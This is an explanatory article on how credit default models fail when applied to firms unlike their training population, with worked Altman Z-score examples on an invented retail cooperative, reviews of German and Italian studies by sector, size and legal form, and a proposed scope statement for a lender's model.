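# Detecting when a learned model is applied to a population it was not trained on

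## Why a model can fail on firms unlike those it learned from

A predictive model is a formula that analysts fit to past cases with known outcomes and then use to predict the outcomes of new cases. Doctors use such models to estimate the risk of a heart attack, regulators to estimate the toxicity of a chemical, and lenders to estimate the chance that a firm will stop paying its debts. Statisticians call the kind of cases that supplied the data the training population, and the kind of cases the model is used on the application population. Good results on the training population are a reason to expect good results on the application population only if the two are alike. When they differ, the formula still returns a number, and users cannot tell from that number that the case is unlike the training cases. Company default models are convenient for studying this problem because firms differ in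 sector, size and legal form, and these differences affect their accounts.

### What a default model learns from accounts

A default model estimates a firm's probability of default (PD), the chance that it fails to meet its debts within a set period, usually a year. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, builds its model from financial statements and uses statistical methods to pick the ratios that together best predict the one-year PD. The commonest form is logistic regression:

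PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Each x is a figure from the accounts. Fitting the model means choosing the constant a and the weights b that make the PDs agree as closely as possible with the failures and survivals in the data.

*The Bank of Italy's statistical model for the credit assessment* (Narizzano, Orlandi and Scalia, 2024) describes a model that estimates the probability of default (PD) of about 370,000 Italian firms every month. As a loan officer would expect, firms that went on to default had heavier interest burdens and less equity. In the data for 2014 to 2019, interest consumed a median 57% of operating earnings at these firms and 20% at the others, while equity came to 10% of net debt at the defaulting firms and 25% at the rest. The Bank of Italy counts a firm as in default when its troubled loans exceed both 500 euros and 5% of what it owes the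 banking system for three consecutive months, and 2.96% of firms met this definition in 2019. *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026), also based on Italian company accounts, counts only bankruptcies, and its rate is 1.42%. Because the definitions differ, a PD from one model cannot replace a PD from the other, even for the same firm.

Everything such a model has learned is in the values of a and the b's. These values reflect how ratios and failures went together among the training firms but don't describe the firms themselves, so the formula can be calculated for a theatre as easily as for a steelmaker. This has been an issue from the start. Edward Altman's 1968 Z-score, the pioneering multi-ratio formula for predicting bankruptcy, came from a sample of manufacturers covering 1946 to 1965, and practitioners have since used the same technique on non-financial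 firms worldwide.

The worked examples use an invented case. A lender has a model that takes three inputs and was trained on 1,000 private limited-liability manufacturers. The lender then receives an application from a retail cooperative, a shop that its members own.

| Input | Manufacturers: mean | Manufacturers: standard deviation | Retail cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity / assets | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
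| Natural log of total assets (euros) | 15.5 | 1.0 | 13.0 |
| Sales / assets | 1.4 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

The log figures correspond to assets of about 5.4 million euros for a typical manufacturer and about 442,000 euros for the cooperative. None of the cooperative's figures is unusual for a shop. Shops own little besides stock and sell that stock many times a year, so their sales are high relative to their assets. But the model learned its three weights entirely from manufacturers, and it will still calculate a PD for the cooperative.

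### Three ways for two populations to differ

If x is the set of a firm's accounts that a model takes as input, and y is the firm's outcome, default or survival, then a population is a joint distribution P(x, y). This distribution can be factored in two ways. One is P(x), how common each set of accounts is, times P(y|x), the chance of default given those accounts. The other is P(y), the overall default rate, times P(x|y), what the accounts of failing and surviving firms look like. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) organized the field's scattered terms by which of these factors changes.

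Covariate shift means that P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a lender might move from medium-sized manufacturers to small ones, among which thin equity is more common, while a small manufacturer still fails as often as a medium-sized one with the same ratios.

In prior shift, also called label shift or target shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, an analyst with few examples of failure might train a model on 500 failed firms and 500 survivors, then use it on a portfolio where 3% fail. The features of failed firms have the same distribution in both datasets, as do those of survivors, and only the proportion of failures differs.

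Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). A manufacturer with an equity ratio of 0.10 owes nearly all its debt to banks and suppliers, while a cooperative with the same ratio may owe part of its debt to its own members, who are slower to demand repayment. The two firms then have different chances of default despite having the same equity ratio.

Strictly, prior shift also changes P(y|x), because a firm with a given set of accounts is more likely to fail where failures are more common. But this change follows a simple rule, given below, whereas a concept shift can take any form.

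Real populations combine covariate shift and concept shift. The median ratio of interest to sales is 1.1% at Italian trading companies, 1.4% at industrial ones and 11.2% at real-estate companies, which borrow against buildings and sell little. Across all sectors, the median for firms that defaulted was 3.7%. On this input alone, a model fitted to factories and shops would therefore rate the typical property company as much riskier than the typical firm that defaulted. The difference in the ratio between sectors is covariate shift. An 11% ratio also very probably implies a different risk for a landlord than for a factory, which is concept shift. Narizzano and colleagues deal with this by fitting eleven accounting sub-models, divided by six broad sectors and by how detailed the firm's accounts are.

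Default rates are no easier to interpret. In the Bank of Italy's data the rate fell from 7.01% in 2014 to 2.96% in 2019, a change attributed to easier money, a better economy and the exit of weak firms. The exits changed which accounts were common, and the better economy presumably lowered the risk for firms with the same accounts, so the fall was probably not prior shift alone. In the Dutch court records behind *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026), differences between sectors account for much of the variation in bankruptcies, and differences between years account for less. A higher failure rate in one sector could come from any or all of the three shifts.

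A lender cannot always tell from the data which kind of shift has occurred. Before outcomes in the new population are known, the lender sees only new x's, and a surplus of weak-looking firms could mean either that weak accounts have become more common (covariate shift) or that failures have (prior shift). *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states formally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate prior shift from covariate shift. The lender has to choose between them using some knowledge of how the two populations arose.

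### Ranking and calibration break separately

Different kinds of shift affect different aspects of a model's performance. One aspect is ranking, usually measured by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random failing firm a higher PD than a random surviving one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Another aspect is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates: among firms with a PD of 4%, about 4% should default. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, points out that the AUC depends only on P(x|y) and calibration only on P(y|x). Prior shift therefore makes a calibrated model miscalibrated without changing its AUC, while covariate shift changes the AUC but leaves a well-calibrated model calibrated.

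Under prior shift, moving from the sample of 500 failures and 500 survivors to a portfolio with a 3% default rate multiplies every firm's odds of default by the same factor. By Bayes' rule, that factor is (0.03/0.97) ÷ (0.5/0.5), or about 0.031. A firm that the model puts at 80% has a true PD of about 11%, and one at 20% has a true PD of about 0.8%. The model therefore greatly overstates the probabilities, but the order of the firms and the AUC stay the same.

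Suppose that a model assigns only two PDs, 1% to solid firms and 9% to thin ones, that both are exactly right, and that the training data held equal numbers of each. The AUC is 0.71. In a new portfolio where nine firms in ten are thin, every PD is still exactly right, but the AUC falls to 0.55, because most comparisons between a failure and a survivor are now between two thin firms, which have the same PD. A validation team that tracked only the AUC would wrongly report that the model was broken, when the AUC fell only because the firms in the new portfolio are more alike in risk.

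Van Amsterdam checked the pattern by simulating three medical settings with low, medium and high risk. He trained a model in each setting and tested it in all three, once with the inputs causing the outcome and once with the outcome causing the inputs, and the two kinds of model differed as the theory predicts. His real-world evidence is weaker. In published validations of heart-disease models, the AUC did vary more for models that forecast a future event, but only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic models, which he needed for comparison.

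Default prediction is a forecast, so on this account a change in the mix of firms should lower the AUC but leave calibration intact. That holds only if the new setting affects default solely through the inputs. If the setting affects default directly, van Amsterdam notes, neither property holds, and data from the old setting cannot be used to predict how well the model will do. Sector and legal form seem very likely to affect default directly. Accounting ratios are also hard to treat as causes. Thin equity can make a firm fail, but it is often the result of years of losses caused by something else, such as a bad manager.

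Under concept shift, there is no guarantee for either measure. Some evidence suggests that it is also more damaging in practice than covariate shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and TabPFN v2, a neural network pretrained for tables of data, on nine datasets with known shifts. Both were less accurate on the concept-shift datasets than on the covariate-shift ones. The concept-shift datasets may have been harder for other reasons, so this comparison is only suggestive. Measuring how much accuracy a default model loses from one group of firms to another requires data on firms.

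### The density ratio

Under covariate shift there is a remedy, and the way it fails is instructive. The density ratio of a set of accounts is its frequency in the application population divided by its frequency in the training population:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_train(x)

If retailers are 5% of the training data and 50% of the portfolio, each retailer in the training data gets a weight of 50/5 = 10, and each other firm gets 50/95, or about 0.53. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace the use of these weights to correct for covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, and give a short proof that they work. The weighted average error over the training firms equals the expected error in the new population, because P_train(x) times the weight is P_new(x). The analyst can therefore refit or re-test the model for the new portfolio without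 any new outcomes. The proof assumes that P(y|x) is the same in both populations. Under concept shift it differs, so the weighted data still reflect the training population's relationship between x and y, which is wrong for the new portfolio.

Reweighting makes the refitted model rely on few cases. Among 1,000 training firms there would be 50 retailers, and at a default rate of 3% one or two of them would have failed. Each retailer counts as ten firms in the refit, so these 50 carry half of the total weight. By the usual formula, the squared sum of the weights over the sum of their squares, the weighted sample is equivalent to about 190 equally weighted firms. The problem gets worse as retailers become rarer in training. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the weights can grow without limit where training cases are scarce. A common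 fix is to mix some of the new population into the denominator of the weights. With a 10% admixture, the retailers' weight drops from 10 to about 5.3, and no weight can exceed 10. This makes the estimate steadier but somewhat biased.

With no retailers in training, the ratio is 50 divided by zero. The admixture still produces a finite number, 10 in this example, but the data contain no retailer to apply it to. Formal treatments exclude this situation from the start. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), for example, defines the ratio only where the training distribution covers the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves the stronger result that where the training population has no cases, its P(y|x) is arbitrary, meaning that any value is consistent with that population. Whether a concept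 shift has occurred there therefore has no answer, even with a larger sample from the same population. The paper proposes matching new cases to nearby training cases and comparing outcomes across the pairs. This gives a well-defined measure of the shift, but it needs outcomes from the new population, which a lender facing its first cooperatives does not have.

The invented model does not use sector as an input, so its density ratio for the cooperative depends on whether any manufacturer had similar accounts. Probably none did. If sales/assets followed a bell curve, fewer than one manufacturer in a thousand would reach 3.2, and fewer still would also have low equity and small size. A distance formula can measure how unusual this combination is. A second cooperative might have equity of 0.30, assets of 5 million euros and sales/assets of 1.4. Its density ratio would be unremarkable, and it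 would pass every check on the three inputs. If member ownership changes the odds of default, the model is wrong about this firm too, and someone would have to check its legal form to notice the problem.

### Where the applicability domain comes from

The remedy, defining a model's "domain of applicability", got its name from chemists. They build models, known as QSARs (quantitative structure-activity relationships), that predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, and regulators wanted to know when they could accept a prediction in place of a laboratory test. In March 2002 a workshop in Setúbal, Portugal, proposed a list of requirements, including a definition of the model's domain, and experts then tried the list out on eleven case studies (OECD, *Report from the Expert Group on (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationships*, 2004). The OECD, an intergovernmental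 organisation of mostly industrialised countries, adopted a reworded version in November 2004. Its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) lists "a defined domain of applicability" as the third of five principles, on the ground that such models are simplifications, reliable only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms.

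The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) shifted assessment from the model to each prediction, after experience showed that a valid model can still give unacceptable predictions. An assessor now checks whether each substance falls within the model's applicability domain and, if it is clearly outside, sets the prediction aside unless there is a good reason to keep it. The idea of an applicability domain has since spread beyond chemistry, and *Applicability Domain for Trustable Predictions* (Yang and Kar, 2025) treats it as part of machine learning in general.

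A warning in the 2023 framework about toxicity models applies almost unchanged to firms. Some of these models check a molecule against a list of harmful fragments and classify it as inactive if it contains none of them. The molecule may be harmless, or it may contain a dangerous fragment that was never on the list. Similarly, the credit model has no input for the cooperative's member loans, so they don't affect the probability of default it predicts.

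## How much accuracy is lost across sector, size and legal form

Altman revised his Z-score twice for firms outside its training population, and the resulting formulas can classify the same firm in opposite ways. *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies* (Altman, 2000) describes how he built them. He matched 33 bankrupt manufacturers by industry and size with 33 that survived, and kept five of 22 candidate ratios. He then used discriminant analysis, which finds the weights that put the average scores of two groups as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each group. The bankrupt firms averaged −0.29 and the survivors 5.02, so a high score is a good sign, unlike a high PD.

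### Altman's scores and one cooperative

One of the five ratios uses the market value of a firm's shares, which unlisted firms do not have. For private firms, Altman replaced market value with book equity and refitted every weight to produce Z′. For non-manufacturers, he also dropped sales/assets, because it varies so much between industries, and refitted the weights again, which gave Z″.

The table applies these scores to the retail cooperative, using further figures from its accounts: working capital, retained earnings, and earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT). Equity is 0.10 of assets, so liabilities are 0.90 of assets and equity/liabilities is 0.11.

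| | Cooperative | Z (listed manufacturers) | Z′ (private firms) | Z″ (non-manufacturers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working capital / assets | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.717 | 6.56 |
| Retained earnings / assets | 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.847 | 3.26 |
| EBIT / assets | 0.02 | 3.3 | 3.107 | 6.72 |
| Equity / liabilities | 0.11 | 0.6 (market value) | 0.420 | 1.05 |
| Sales / assets | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.998 | none |
| "Distress" below | | 1.81 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
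| "Safe" above | | 2.99 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| Cooperative's score | | no share price | 3.38 | 0.74 |

Z′ puts the cooperative shop in the safe zone, and Z″ puts it in distress. Sales account for 3.19 of its 3.38 points in Z′, so the shop would still count as safe with no equity, working capital, retained earnings or profit. Raising sales/assets from the typical manufacturer's 1.4 to the shop's 3.2 adds 1.80 points, more than the width of the grey area between distress and safety (1.67).

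Published versions of the zones differ. Altman originally used a single cut-off of 2.675 for Z, which gave the fewest errors in his first tests, but by 2000 he preferred 1.81 as more realistic. The upper boundary of 2.99 comes from Altman's 2019 lecture slides, *50 Years of Altman Z-Score*. *Validity of traditional bankruptcy prediction models during crisis periods*, Oberhößel's 2025–26 master's thesis at the Louvain School of Management, uses boundaries of 1.10 and 2.60 for Z″.

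Oberhößel and Altman's slides both give the formula for Z″ with an added constant of 3.25. Altman introduced that constant for emerging-market companies so that a score of zero would match a bond in default. On that scale, the average bond rated CCC+, a very weak grade, scores 3.20. The boundary of 2.60 would classify such a bond as safe, so it must belong to the version without the constant. An analyst who added the constant but kept that boundary would give the cooperative 3.99 and classify it as safe.

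German data suggest that high sales deserve less credit in retailing than Z′ gives them. Förstemann (2011), in *Improvements in rating models for the German corporate sector*, a Bundesbank discussion paper, fitted a separate logistic regression to each sector. In trade, higher sales/assets did go with fewer insolvencies, but a rise from 1.4 to 3.2 multiplies the odds of insolvency by only about 0.63. The weight on earnings in that model is 28 times the weight on sales, compared with about three times in Z′. Förstemann's earnings figure, unlike the one in Z′, adds back depreciation, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. Z″ is therefore probably the better guide for a shop, though one invented firm can't show whether its result is right.

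Altman intended Z′ for private firms and Z″ for non-manufacturers, but he evidently fitted both to the same listed manufacturers as before. The classification results he reports for each come from groups of 33 bankrupt and 33 surviving firms, and he says he lacked a database of private firms on which to test Z′ extensively. *Financial Distress Prediction in an International Context* still applied Z″ to companies in 34 countries. Outside the United States and China, most of those companies were private.

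### The scores on later firms and other sectors

Altman kept testing Z on new failures, using accounts from one year before each event. With the 2.675 cut-off, it identified 82% of 86 distressed companies from 1969 to 1975, 85% of 110 from 1976 to 1995, and 94% of 120 from 1997 to 1999. These rates are high, but they cover only firms that failed, and Z was also flagging more and more firms that did not. By 1999 more than 20% of US industrial companies had a Z below 1.81, while a far smaller share goes bankrupt in a year.

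Oberhößel's thesis counts both missed bankruptcies and false alarms. It draws on 104,367 annual accounts of listed non-financial US firms from 1998 to 2022. It identifies bankruptcies by the reason a company left the Compustat database, the same kind of marker that Grice and Ingram (2001) used in *Tests of the generalizability of Altman's bankruptcy prediction model*. The error rates come from a smaller held-out sample of 148 bankrupt and 2,960 other firm-years. The thesis applies each score with its published weights.

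| Score and cut-off | Failures missed | Healthy firms flagged | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z, 2.675 | 23.0% | 52.0% | 37.5% |
| Z, 1.81 | 31.1% | 39.7% | 35.4% |
| Z″, 2.60 | 20.9% | 54.6% | 37.8% |
| Z″, 1.10 | 30.4% | 40.4% | 35.4% |

Guessing at random would give an average error rate of 50%, and Z's average on Altman's own test samples from the 1960s was 12.5%, so Z has lost most of its original advantage over guessing. Z″, the version for a wider range of firms, does no better here than Z, so dropping the ratio that differs most obviously between industries did not make the formula general.

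Part of the reason is retained earnings, the profits a firm has kept since its founding. In Altman's sample, the survivors had retained earnings of 35.5% of assets and the bankrupt firms had accumulated losses of 62.6%, so the ratio separated them well. Listed companies now include many young technology firms that run losses for years while investors keep funding them. Oberhößel notes that Amazon reported negative retained earnings for its first eleven years on the stock market. When she refitted Z to the newer data, the weight on this ratio fell from 1.4 to −0.03. That looks like concept shift, along with covariate shift because accumulated losses are now so common.

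Refitting the weights on Z's five ratios raised its average error to 43.1%, while the error of refitted Z″ stayed about the same, at 35.2%. The lowest average error, 30.4%, came from refitting the O-score, a nine-input formula that James Ohlson published in 1980.

The thesis allows one rough comparison between the loss due to sector and the loss due to the fifty years that have passed. With the 1.10 cut-off, Z″ had an average error of 26.0% among manufacturers and 35.4% among all firms, as one would expect if a formula from manufacturers works best on manufacturers. But the held-out sample contained only eight bankrupt manufacturers, of which Z″ missed two. If it had missed one more, the average error among manufacturers would have risen by about six points, closing most of the gap. Even 26% is twice the error that Altman reported, so age alone seems to have caused much of the loss.

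For the other industries, the thesis reports the best of eight combinations of formula and cut-off, chosen by their results on the held-out firms, so every figure is somewhat optimistic. In wholesale and retail, the best average error was still 32.8%, and the chosen formula missed 11 of 24 bankruptcies. In energy, the chosen formula caught all nine failures but also flagged 57.7% of the healthy firms, whose earnings swing with prices. Six of the ten industry groups had fewer than ten failures.

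### What a pooled model loses on groups it has seen

A lender more often faces a milder version of the problem. It has fitted one model to firms of every kind and wants to know whether that model works badly for the smaller groups. Förstemann studied this question with enough data to give a usable answer.

Förstemann's data come from the Bundesbank, which until 1997 bought commercial bills from banks after checking the issuing company's accounts. It later recorded whether the company had entered insolvency proceedings within 24 months. After cleaning, he had 318,824 financial statements for 1994 to 2002. His model has six inputs: earnings, equity and sales (each divided by assets), the share of debt owed to banks, the share of debt due within a year, and the logarithm of total assets. He fitted one pooled model and a set of group models to a random 80% of the statements, compared their AUCs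 on the other 20%, and repeated this a hundred times.

Sector models raised the overall AUC from 0.784 to 0.804, size models from 0.785 to 0.797, and legal-form models from 0.785 to 0.794. The results for single groups vary a good deal more:

| Group | Statements | AUC, pooled model | AUC, group's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 139,041 | 0.785 | 0.789 |
| Construction | 24,310 | 0.707 | 0.737 |
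| Transport and communications | 8,642 | 0.646 | 0.696 |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 4,463 | 0.807 | 0.798 |
| Mining, energy and water | 4,125 | 0.829 | 0.896 |
| Micro firms | 145,230 | 0.755 | 0.763 |
| Large firms | 16,495 | 0.775 | 0.806 |
| Limited-liability companies (GmbH) | 167,451 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| Stock corporations | 6,919 | 0.789 | 0.822 |
| Cooperatives | 4,392 | 0.778 | 0.811 |

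Big groups gain almost nothing from their own model because the pooled model is already fitted mostly to them. As Förstemann points out, the gains are mostly in small groups that behave differently. Agriculture is the exception. Its own model ranks firms worse than the pooled model does, and had only 22 failures in nine years to learn from, which is very few for fitting several weights. Mining, energy and water had only ten, so its large gain was measured on about two failures in each test sample and deserves little trust.

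The overall gain of 0.020 from separate sector models also overstates the improvement within sectors, which averages only about 0.009 when each sector's change is weighted by its number of statements. Most of the rest probably comes from comparisons between firms in different sectors. The overall AUC includes these comparisons, such as whether a failing builder ranks as riskier than a surviving wholesaler, and eleven models, each with its own constant, can move whole sectors up or down the ranking. If so, a pooled model with one extra constant per sector would capture much of the benefit.

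Förstemann's test slightly favours the group models in two ways. He split the data by statement, so accounts of the same company from different years could appear in both the training and test sets, and a model for a small group can partly memorise its few failing firms. His significance tests compare a hundred splits of the same statements, so they measure variation between splits, which is much smaller than the variation between different sets of companies. The database also contains few very small firms. The direction of the gains is credible, but I would not rely on the third decimal place.

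### Size and legal form change what the ratios mean

The AUC gains are modest, but the weights differ sharply between size classes. In Förstemann's pooled model the weight on log total assets is +0.163, which makes larger firms slightly riskier at equal ratios. Fitted by size class, the weight is +0.317 for micro firms, zero for small ones, −0.419 for medium-sized ones and −0.451 for large ones. The pooled weight describes no class well, because size goes with more recorded insolvencies among the smallest firms and fewer among the largest. The weight on the share of debt owed to banks also rises with firm size, from practically no effect in micro firms (0.018) to a strong one in large firms (2.342).

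For legal form, the clearest contrast is between cooperatives and GmbHs, the ordinary German limited-liability company. The weight on earnings is −10.4 in the cooperative model and −4.1 in the GmbH model, and the weight on equity is −6.3 and −4.1 respectively. The two inputs that describe the make-up of a firm's debt matter for GmbHs but are not statistically significant for cooperatives. This fits the idea that debts to members differ from debts to banks. The equity weight fits less well with the idea that thin equity is less alarming in a cooperative, because a fall in the equity ratio from 0.30 to 0.10 multiplies the odds of insolvency by about 3.5 in the cooperative model and 2.3 in the GmbH model.

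The cooperative weights, however, are not very reliable. The model's AUC was 0.851 on the statements used to fit it and 0.811 on held-out ones, which suggests that it partly fitted noise. Förstemann also fitted a second model, with ten variables from a commercial Moody's rating tool. For cooperatives, it implied that more cash flow relative to debt makes insolvency more likely, which is hard to believe.

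Poli, Giuliani and Baccarini (2023), in *Relevance of the Legal Form of Companies for Bankruptcy Prediction*, examined the same divide among small Italian firms. Their sample had 436 cooperatives and 436 joint-stock or limited-liability companies, and half of each group had entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018 or 2019. Using accounts from two years before the outcome, they fitted a general model, a cooperative model and a company model on two-thirds of the firms and tested all three on the rest. Fitting a separate model for each legal form made almost no difference to AUC. On cooperatives the general model had an AUC of 0.89 and the cooperative model 0.90, while on companies the general and company models both had 0.86.

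The case for separate models rests on one other result, the number of failing companies each model caught. With a cut-off at a predicted probability of 0.50, the general model caught 58 of the 74 in the test sample (78%) and the company model caught 65 (88%). The difference had a p-value of 0.039 in a paired test. Poli and colleagues prefer the company model because missing a failure usually costs more than a false alarm.

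But the company model also cleared fewer healthy firms, 54 of 74 (73%) compared with 59 (80%) for the general model. It put 85 of the 148 companies above 0.50, compared with 73 for the general model. Lowering a cut-off has the same effect, and since the two AUCs are the same, a lower cut-off on the general model would probably have caught about as many failures with about as many false alarms. Equal AUCs do not guarantee this, because two models can rank equally well overall and differ in one part of the score range. Testing it would mean lowering the general model's cut-off until it, too, cleared only 54 healthy firms, then counting the failures it caught, but the paper does not report that comparison. The paper gives a p-value of 0.109 for the drop in healthy firms cleared, but 74 firms are too few to rule out a real loss.

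The company model's extra false alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where half of the firms had failed. In a portfolio where 3% fail, the company model would catch about three more failures per thousand firms than the general model but wrongly flag about 66 more healthy ones.

### Groups the model has never seen

Neither Förstemann nor Poli and colleagues tested a model on a group that had been left out of its training data. Their pooled models were trained on some cooperatives, and in the Italian case half of the training firms were cooperatives. A lender whose model was trained only on manufacturers is in a worse position, so a small loss of accuracy in a pooled model doesn't show that the lender's loss would also be small.

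Förstemann's figures nevertheless allow an estimate for one legal form, cooperatives. They made up only 1.4% of his statements, too small a share to have much effect on the seven numbers fitted in a logistic regression with six inputs. The pooled model is therefore nearly the one he would have obtained with no cooperatives at all. Its AUC on cooperatives was 0.778, against 0.811 for their own model, and the gap of 0.033 is a fair estimate of the ranking accuracy lost on an unseen legal form. This reasoning would not apply to a more flexible method, such as a set of decision trees, which could have learned separate rules for even a small group if the inputs identified it. It also does not apply to a model trained on a narrower population, because Förstemann's other firms covered every sector and size and included many shops.

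AUC also leaves out the level of the PDs. Förstemann reports no calibration by group, and Poli and colleagues balanced their sample so that exactly half of each group failed, which removes any difference in failure rates before the comparison begins. Their published weights do allow a calculation for the invented cooperative. The Italian cooperative model uses only liabilities/assets and log assets:

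z = 2.34 × 0.90 + 0.52 × 13.0 − 9.16 = −0.29

That is a probability of 43% in the balanced sample, or about 2.3% after the prior-shift correction if 3% of firms fail. The company model, which saw no cooperatives, also uses the ratio of cash to current liabilities. If that ratio is 0.10, its result is:

z = 3.77 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 13.0 − 1.86 × 0.10 − 7.08 = 0.03

This is 51%, or about 3.1% after the correction. The company model penalizes the shop's debts more heavily, as expected. Among the Italian training firms, the median surviving cooperative had debts equal to 89% of its assets, much closer to the median failed company (96%) than to the median surviving one (75%). The other terms in the company model offset about three-quarters of this extra penalty, but the PD is still over a third higher. An error of that size would matter for the price of a loan, but it is much less serious than the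 contradiction between Z′ and Z″.

Size can cause larger errors. The cooperative's log assets are 2.5 below those of the typical manufacturer. That difference multiplies the odds of insolvency by about 0.45 with Förstemann's weight for micro firms, and by about 3.1 with the weight for large firms. A lender with data only on large firms would raise its estimate of the cooperative's risk because it is small, although among micro firms lower assets go with lower risk. The lender could not detect this error from its own data, because the negative weight is statistically significant and reasonable among large firms.

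## Stating which cases a model may be used on

A lender with data only on large firms can record that limit in a scope statement. The statement describes the training population by attributes that a clerk can look up for a new firm before running the model, such as sector code, legal form and total assets. Each line becomes a scope rule that the new firm has to meet.

### From the training sample to a set of rules

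Analysts should describe the firms that remained after cleaning, which often differ from the firms they set out to collect. A database search for "all manufacturers" may return no tobacco makers, and cleaning removes some of the firms it does return. The table gives a full statement for the invented model, assuming that its 1,000 firms are German GmbHs with one set of accounts each and that 30 of them defaulted. NACE is the EU's classification of business activities, and HGB is the German Commercial Code, which contains the country's ordinary accounting rules.

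| Attribute | The 1,000 training firms | Rule for a new firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Manufacturing (NACE Rev. 2, divisions 10–33), but no tobacco makers (12) and only two petroleum processors (19) | Main activity in divisions 10–33, except 12 and 19 |
| Legal form | GmbH | GmbH in the commercial register |
| Size | Total assets of 500,000 to 50 million euros | Same range |
| Listing | No listed shares or bonds | Same |
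| Country | Germany | Registered office and main business in Germany |
| Accounting standard | HGB, accounts of the single company, twelve months | Same |
| Period | Financial years 2021–2023, outcomes to the end of 2025 | Accounts at most 18 months old; model expires at the end of 2027 unless a review extends it |
| Outcome | Over 90 days late on a material debt, or unlikely to pay, within a year; definition as of 2021 | Lender needs a one-year PD on that definition |
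| Cleaning | Analysts dropped firms under two years old, without sales, with negative equity, already in default, or with over a quarter of assets in shares of other companies | None of these features |

Each rule gives a pass, a fail or an unknown, and the lender uses the model only for a firm that passes all nine. An unknown counts as a fail until someone finds the missing fact. The sector and legal-form rules list what is allowed because a list of forbidden sectors and forms would let through any that nobody had thought of. The toxicity models' lists of harmful fragments had the same problem, since they let through harmful fragments that were not on them.

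The retail cooperative fails on sector, legal form and size. The second cooperative, which has a typical manufacturer's accounts, fails on sector and legal form.

The accounting rule matters because the same firm can report different ratios under different standards. Under the international standards (IFRS), a firm records most of its leases as assets and debts, while under HGB it usually leaves a factory lease off the balance sheet. Suppose a manufacturer reports equity/assets of 0.30 and sales/assets of 1.4 under HGB, and recording its leases would add a quarter to its assets. Under IFRS it would report about 0.24 and 1.12, and the model would give it a different PD.

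No new firm can fall within the training period, so the period rule has to limit how old the accounts can be and how long the model can be used. The end-of-2027 limit is a judgement, because the sample contains no information on how quickly the relation between accounts and default will change.

The outcome rule is about what the lender wants to know, and it needs a date because regulators revise the definition of default. In May 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks and their supervisors, raised an exceptional limit on late payment from 30 to 90 days for invoices that a bank has bought outright from the seller (A&O Shearman, *EBA final guidelines on application of definition of default under CRR*, 2026). Banks should then record fewer defaults among the customers who owe on such invoices, so a model fitted to older data would tend to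 overstate those customers' PDs. The EBA kept the 1% threshold for debt restructuring, the loss of value above which a restructuring counts as a default (Regulation Tomorrow, *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines*, 2026). A lender that makes only ordinary loans can therefore probably ignore the amendment.

Country used to matter partly because supervisors applied the definition of default differently. In November 2026 the EBA reported a high degree of consistency across the EU and EEA countries it had reviewed, which weakens that reason for not using a German model in Austria. Insolvency law, tax and accounting rules still differ between countries, and any of these differences can change the chance of default for a given set of accounts.

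Cleaning rules are easy to forget because they exist only in the analysts' code. Here the analysts dropped firms with negative equity, perhaps because some of the values looked like typing errors. The lender therefore has no score for firms that owe more than they own, which are among those it most needs to worry about. The credit officer should see "not scored, negative equity" rather than a blank that looks like a clean record.

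The table omits one attribute, approval by the lender, because no register contains it. The lender had approved all 1,000 firms, so the data include none that it turned down. The closest substitute for a rule is to apply the credit policy of those years first and score only the applicants who meet it. If the lender later relaxes its policy, the borrowers this adds are outside the training population, even if they pass all nine rules.

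### Cases that the rules do not settle

A sector code records what a firm did when the code was last updated. A furniture maker that closed its workshop and now imports and resells furniture may keep its manufacturing code for years. The lender can ask applicants what share of their sales comes from goods they make, and can treat a code as unknown if nobody has confirmed it in, say, two years. The lender also has to record which edition of the classification the code comes from, because a revision can move an activity to another division, and statistical offices began moving from NACE Rev. 2 to Rev. 2.1 in 2025.

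Outdated codes can also distort the training sample. Suppose the analysts select manufacturers by today's codes but use accounts from 2021. Surviving firms that have since left manufacturing are left out, while failed firms keep the code they had when they closed, so the sample overstates the default rate. The analysts should use the code on record at the date of the accounts.

EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) list missing and outdated data among the deficiencies that a bank must identify and correct as far as it can. The bank must cover the remaining uncertainty by adding a margin of conservatism to the estimated PD. The EBA also wants extra conservatism when a current borrower's information is out of date. These additions protect the bank against some errors, but the PD still comes from a formula for manufacturers, and the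 furniture importer is now a trader.

Holding companies are a harder problem because their accounts can look very healthy. Suppose a GmbH has assets of 10 million euros, of which 9 million is its stake in a factory company, and debts of 2 million, so its equity ratio is 0.80. The factory company has assets of 45 million and debts of 36 million. Replacing the stake with the factory company's own assets and debts gives combined assets of 46 million, debts of 38 million and an equity ratio of 0.17. A model that treats a high equity ratio as a sign of safety would rate the holding company as very safe, though it can repay its loan only if the factory pays dividends. Such a firm should have a holding-company code and fail the sector rule, but some holding companies carry the code of the business they own, and the limit on shares in other companies is meant to catch them.

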